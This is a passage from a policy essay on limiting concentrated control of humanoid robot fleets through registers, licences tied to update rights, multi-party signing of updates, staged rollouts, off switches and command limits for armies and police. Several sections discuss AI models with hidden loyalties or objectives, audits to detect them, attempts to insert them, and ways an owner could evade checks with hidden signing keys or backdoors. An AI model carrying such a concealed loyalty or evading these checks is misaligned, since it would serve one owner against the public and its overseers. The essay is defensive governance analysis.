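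The regulation also covers a "substantial modification" to a machine after its sale, meaning a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates enough new risk to require extra protection. If a warehouse operator reprogrammed its robots to lift heavier loads, that might count, but an update planned by the manufacturer would not. This is reasonable in a law about accidents, because the manufacturer should have designed the machine with its updates in mind. But a limit on fleets would most need to cover the manufacturer, and this definition excludes its planned updates.

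China has gone further in tracking individual robots. In May 2026 it launched a platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character code for its country, manufacturer, model and serial number. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies had coded over 28,000 robots, and describes the rule as "no code, no market access". The rule may not be fully in force yet. eWeek's *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears* reports that Hubei province was waiting for national standards before starting official numbering. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the industry ministry was still consulting on how to define the identifiers, as part of a plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028.

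Some of those standards now exist. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator approved six in the autumn, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings. The perception standard has a GB/T number, which means it is recommended, not compulsory. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that under ethics guidelines issued at the end of November, robots should stay controllable under human oversight.

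These measures deal with quality, compatibility and responsibility for defects. The Chinese state needs a limit on private fleets less than other states do, because it has many other ways to give companies orders. Yu Xiuming, a senior standards official, said the new system allows "full-territory control" of humanoids, according to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026). That control would help a government equally whether it feared a private fleet or wanted the fleet for itself.

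### Promises and talks about weapons

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including Unitree and Agility Robotics, promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They said they would review their customers' plans where possible, and that they did not object to technologies that governments already used for defence. There is no penalty for breaking the promise, and Tesla didn't sign it. Armies have since put weapons on Unitree's robots without its permission. The companies were worried about misuse by customers, so the letter barely covers a manufacturer that keeps the robots it makes.

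Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention that restricts particularly harmful conventional weapons. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text that nearly all the others support. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject and three, including Russia, voted against. Any treaty would bind the countries that joined it, but they would still have to pass their own laws to restrain a private owner. A treaty on weapons also wouldn't cover unarmed robots.

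A national ban on arming robots, like the Massachusetts bill, would apply directly to the owner. It would be fairly easy to enforce on a street, where a police officer can see a gun, but would work less well in a factory. In Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that regulators should look at what machinery could produce, whatever its intended purpose. They want closer oversight from the start for any drone factory that could quickly and quietly switch to making weapons. They apply the same reasoning to general-purpose robots that an owner could quickly turn into a military force.

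### Registering robots and licensing fleets

A register would be the least intrusive of the new measures. Sagar Vishnoi and two co-authors, writing about India in Mint, propose a central record of each commercial humanoid's owner, operator, manufacturer and software provider. The software provider is the most important entry for concentration of control, but the Chinese code has no segment for it. If one company took over the software of 50,000 robots from another, the robots' codes would stay the same, although the wider platform might record the change.

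A register, together with the workplace reports Liu proposes, could give a regulator most of the information it needs. The regulator would not need a live map of the robots, which could help a thief, a foreign army or a president seize them.

A licence goes further because a company needs permission to exceed a certain size and can lose that permission. Driverless taxis offer a precedent. On 24 October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road there, and two days later in the rest of the country. The suspension took only a letter because Cruise obeyed it. An owner attempting a coup would ignore such a letter, so a licence would restrain him only through controls it had already required him to build into the robots.

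### A licence applied to two fleets

Suppose a company needs a licence once it has more than 5,000 robots, half of Davidson's lowest figure for a drone coup. One company leases 100 robots to each of 100 warehouses, or 10,000 in total. Another leases 100 robots to each of 10,000 warehouses, or a million in total. Each company can update all the robots it leases out. Whether either company needs a licence depends on how the law defines "has".

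| What triggers the licence | 10,000 robots | 1,000,000 robots | Easiest way around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owning more than 5,000 | Caught if the company keeps legal title | Caught if the company keeps legal title | Sell the robots to leasing firms that hold 5,000 each |
| Keeping more than 500 at one site | Not caught | Not caught | None needed |
| Being able to update more than 5,000 | Caught | Caught | Split or hide the update rights |

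Companies could easily avoid the ownership test by leasing their robots. The smaller company would need two leasing firms and the larger one 200. These firms could be ordinary finance companies, unaware that they were helping anybody avoid a licence. The test would also require a licence from a bank that owned 50,000 leased robots but couldn't send instructions to any of them.

A location test misses both fleets. If the legislature lowered the threshold to 50 robots, all 10,100 warehouses would have to apply, each for a hundred machines that stack boxes. The reports should still include location, because 10,000 robots within an hour's walk of a parliament are more worrying than 10,000 spread over a continent.

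The update test should trigger the licence because it detects the concentration, but it has weaknesses too. The larger company could set up 200 subsidiaries, each with its own update server and 5,000 robots, while one engineering team wrote the software for all of them. The law would have to count companies under common control together, as American banking law does. The robot companies might instead be independent but all use a model from one outside developer. If that developer can change the model without their consent, it should need the licence too.

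More subtly, a manufacturer could give customers a formal right to refuse updates but design the robots to stop working after 30 days without one. Regulators should treat that as control by the manufacturer. Customers would have real control if they could refuse updates for a year and still run their warehouses.

Inspectors can check part of this on the robots themselves. A well-designed robot accepts new software only if the file carries a digital signature made with a secret key, so the keys it accepts show who can update it. If the owner added an undeclared key to 1 per cent of the robots, inspectors who tested 299 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The sample needed is almost the same for both fleets, so inspecting the larger one would cost little more. But the inspectors would have to recognise the extra key, and they might miss a well-hidden back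 door. There would also be no update channel to find if the owner had put his plans into the robots before delivery and never needed to contact them again.

### Approving an update to the whole fleet

The most useful licence condition would be that no one person can change every robot. Forethought recommends something similar for AI models, with different teams handling different stages of development, several people reviewing the code, and a fingerprint of the finished model saved in several places. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

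Each robot in a fleet could be set to install a file only if three parties, such as the manufacturer, an outside auditor and a body chosen by the customers, had signed the file's fingerprint. Two managers who both answer to the owner would count as one party. The signers would confirm only that the file was the one the auditor had tested. They could not tell what a model would do by reading its billions of numbers.

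The owner might not need new software, though. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its whole fleet to pull over, using software already in the cars. The condition would therefore have to cover both updates and unusual instructions to large numbers of robots, such as an order to leave their buildings.

Another safeguard is to send an update to a few robots first. A fixed number works better than the 1 per cent of users that software companies often start with, because 1 per cent of the larger fleet is 10,000 robots, as many as the smaller company has in total. If a company could update 1,000 robots on the first day and double the number each day, the smaller fleet would finish in four days and the larger one in ten. Customers would have time to notice strange behaviour before most of the robots received the update.

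Ten days is a long time to leave a security hole open, so urgent fixes need an exception. Because a plotter would claim his update was urgent, the exception could be limited to switching off a faulty function or returning to a version the signers had already approved. In most emergencies, one of these steps would be enough until a full repair could be installed.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

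Approving an update doesn't help much if the approved model secretly serves the owner. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that outside auditors examine models for secret loyalties, with access to each model's internals, its training data and ideally the code and records from its development. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, but teams that could study its training data succeeded. One such experiment is limited evidence about robots, but it suggests that access helps auditors more than long conversations with the model do.

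They also propose a harder test, in which a team tries to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions to see whether the company's safeguards stop it. For a robot maker, this would test the update system and the auditors together.

Forethought warns that audits could still fail because an AI project might know much more about hiding loyalties than outsiders know about detecting them, or because the AI systems that help with the audit might themselves be disloyal. A regulator of robot fleets could reduce the second problem by hiring auditors who use another company's AI, but the first has no easy answer.

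### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. The alternative, in their view, is "AI henchmen" that obey illegal orders. Some human guards refuse to beat a protester for fear of prison, but a robot's designers would have to build it to refuse.

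Forethought recommends law-following as one of the rules for AI, but acknowledges that someone has to decide what an unclear law means. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person gains far too much power. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, it may act on a loophole that no one had noticed. Forethought's most confident advice is to test the system on a very large number of unusual cases before anyone depends on it.

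An owner could shut a legislature by telling each of 10,000 robots to stand in a particular doorway, and each robot might find nothing illegal in its own order. Forethought notes that some misuse becomes visible only across many separate uses of a system, and recommends keeping logs and reviewing them for patterns. With robots, the reviewer would have to see orders to the whole fleet soon enough to act, possibly within minutes.

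Whether a robot fleet follows the law also depends on the rules for updating its model. An owner who can replace the model overnight can swap one that refuses illegal orders for one that obeys them.

### Off switches that customers hold

Customer-held switches avoid the danger of a single master switch in a government office, because a customer who can stop his own hundred robots has little power over anyone else's. Each customer should have a wired control that cuts power to the motors, and a separate one that disconnects the robots from their maker but lets them keep working with their current software. A customer with only the first control would have to close his warehouse to guard against a rumoured threat, so he would probably wait.

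Remote switches are riskier. Vishnoi and his co-authors want protocols for shutting down humanoids remotely, but they also warn that foreign components may contain hidden kill switches. Both concerns are reasonable, because the risk depends on who holds the switch and whether the customer knows about it. A company that keeps all its own robots has no customer to hold one, so a licence could instead give the stop controls at each site to an independent safety officer whom the owner can't dismiss.

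### Limiting one person's votes

Licence conditions on software still leave one person in charge of the company that must follow them. A legislature could cap the share of votes that any person may cast in a company with a very large fleet. In 1960, Germany limited every Volkswagen shareholder to 20 per cent of the votes, however many shares they owned. It removed the cap after the European Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that the law restricted the free movement of capital.

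A 20 per cent cap on any one shareholder's votes would greatly reduce Musk's control of SpaceX but barely change his control of Tesla, where his stake is already about that size. A cap also cannot make other shareholders willing to dismiss a chief executive.

Separating control of the fleet from control of the company might be more practical. The United States already does something like this when a foreign owner buys a company that does classified work. Under a proxy agreement, American citizens approved by the government exercise most of the owner's rights, while the owner keeps the profits. A robot company could give its signing keys to trustees whom its main shareholder can't appoint or remove. Musk could still choose Tesla's products and prices, but he couldn't change every Optimus on his own.

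Forethought also proposes that the AI inside such companies should refuse to help executives undermine oversight by directors or shareholders. An owner trying to get around the trustees would then at least have to do it without the company's AI.

### The same rules for police and armies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want no individual to control enough military robots to stage a coup, and they suggest two ways to prevent this. An army could put each small group of robots under a different junior officer. If it had 10,000 armed robots in groups of 100, a president who wanted 3,000 of them in the capital would need 30 officers to cooperate. Alternatively, large groups of robots could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of plan would need more approvals, and a court could perhaps veto an unlawful order.

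The arrangement with junior officers fits existing armies better and keeps people in positions where they can refuse. Shared approval would be slow in a battle, so an army could limit it to operations at home, where speed usually matters less and the danger of a coup is greater.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, leaving any human insurrection to human soldiers. They want each autonomous weapon to have a remote off switch that people control and that runs on fixed code rather than the AI's judgement. An enemy would try hard to break into such a switch. Giving each officer a switch for only his own group would limit the damage if one were stolen.

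Police forces could use the same rules with smaller numbers. A police chief might command 20 robots on their own authority but need a judge's approval to deploy 200 against a crowd. If a city rented its robots, the update rules for private fleets should also apply, because otherwise the supplier could change what the robots do.

Current American proposals for military robots focus on where the robots come from rather than how many of them one commander could control. For example, a defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would restrict the Pentagon's purchases of humanoids linked to foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

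### Cost, competition and capture

The cost of these checks would fall most heavily on the smaller companies that keep any one owner from dominating. If audits, signatures and inspections cost a company $20 million a year, an assumed figure, that would be $20 per robot for the larger fleet in the example and $2,000 per robot for the smaller one. A company that sells $150,000 Phantoms could absorb $2,000 per robot, but a maker of cheap delivery robots might not. A regulator could reduce the burden on smaller companies by charging per robot and using the money to pay for everyone's audits. It could also require only registration and signed updates for fleets near the threshold.

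Established companies often favour regulation, and the FCC's rule has already divided the industry. Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports that start-up founders call the rule's 65 per cent threshold nearly impossible to meet, and that employees have flown parts in from China in their luggage to keep prototypes going. Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics welcome the rule as protection against cheaper Chinese products. Chinese manufacturers sold nearly 90 per cent of the world's humanoids in 2025, so shutting out their new models could leave American customers with few suppliers. A rule meant to limit foreign control might then make domestic concentration more likely.

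A fleet licence could go wrong in the same way if the largest companies helped to write its conditions. The best protection is probably to make the conditions specific enough that officials have little discretion. A company with the required signatures, audits and switches should get the licence automatically, and should be able to appeal to a court if it doesn't.

The objection about foreign competition is weaker in the American market than abroad. A licence based on update rights would apply there to Unitree's robots as much as to Tesla's, so neither company would gain an advantage. In other markets, an American company would bear costs that a Chinese one wouldn't. But China is imposing its own codes and recall duties even as its government, according to the August Xinhua report, tries to create the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand by the end of 2026. The update limits in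 the example would delay new software by days and wouldn't reduce the number of robots a factory could make.

The complaint that governments exempt themselves is harder to answer, because so far the FCC's action, the European regulation and the Massachusetts bill all make exceptions for the state. Each exemption has an ordinary explanation. For example, a workplace safety rule makes little sense for a weapon. But together the exemptions mean that a president could gather a large robot force under fewer restrictions than a warehouse company would face.

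Armies need weapons that companies shouldn't have, so the rules for the two shouldn't be identical, but the limits on command can be equally strict. A legislature could put both sets of rules in one law, under which the government would lose its power to suspend private licences whenever it failed to report how many robots each of its commanders controls.
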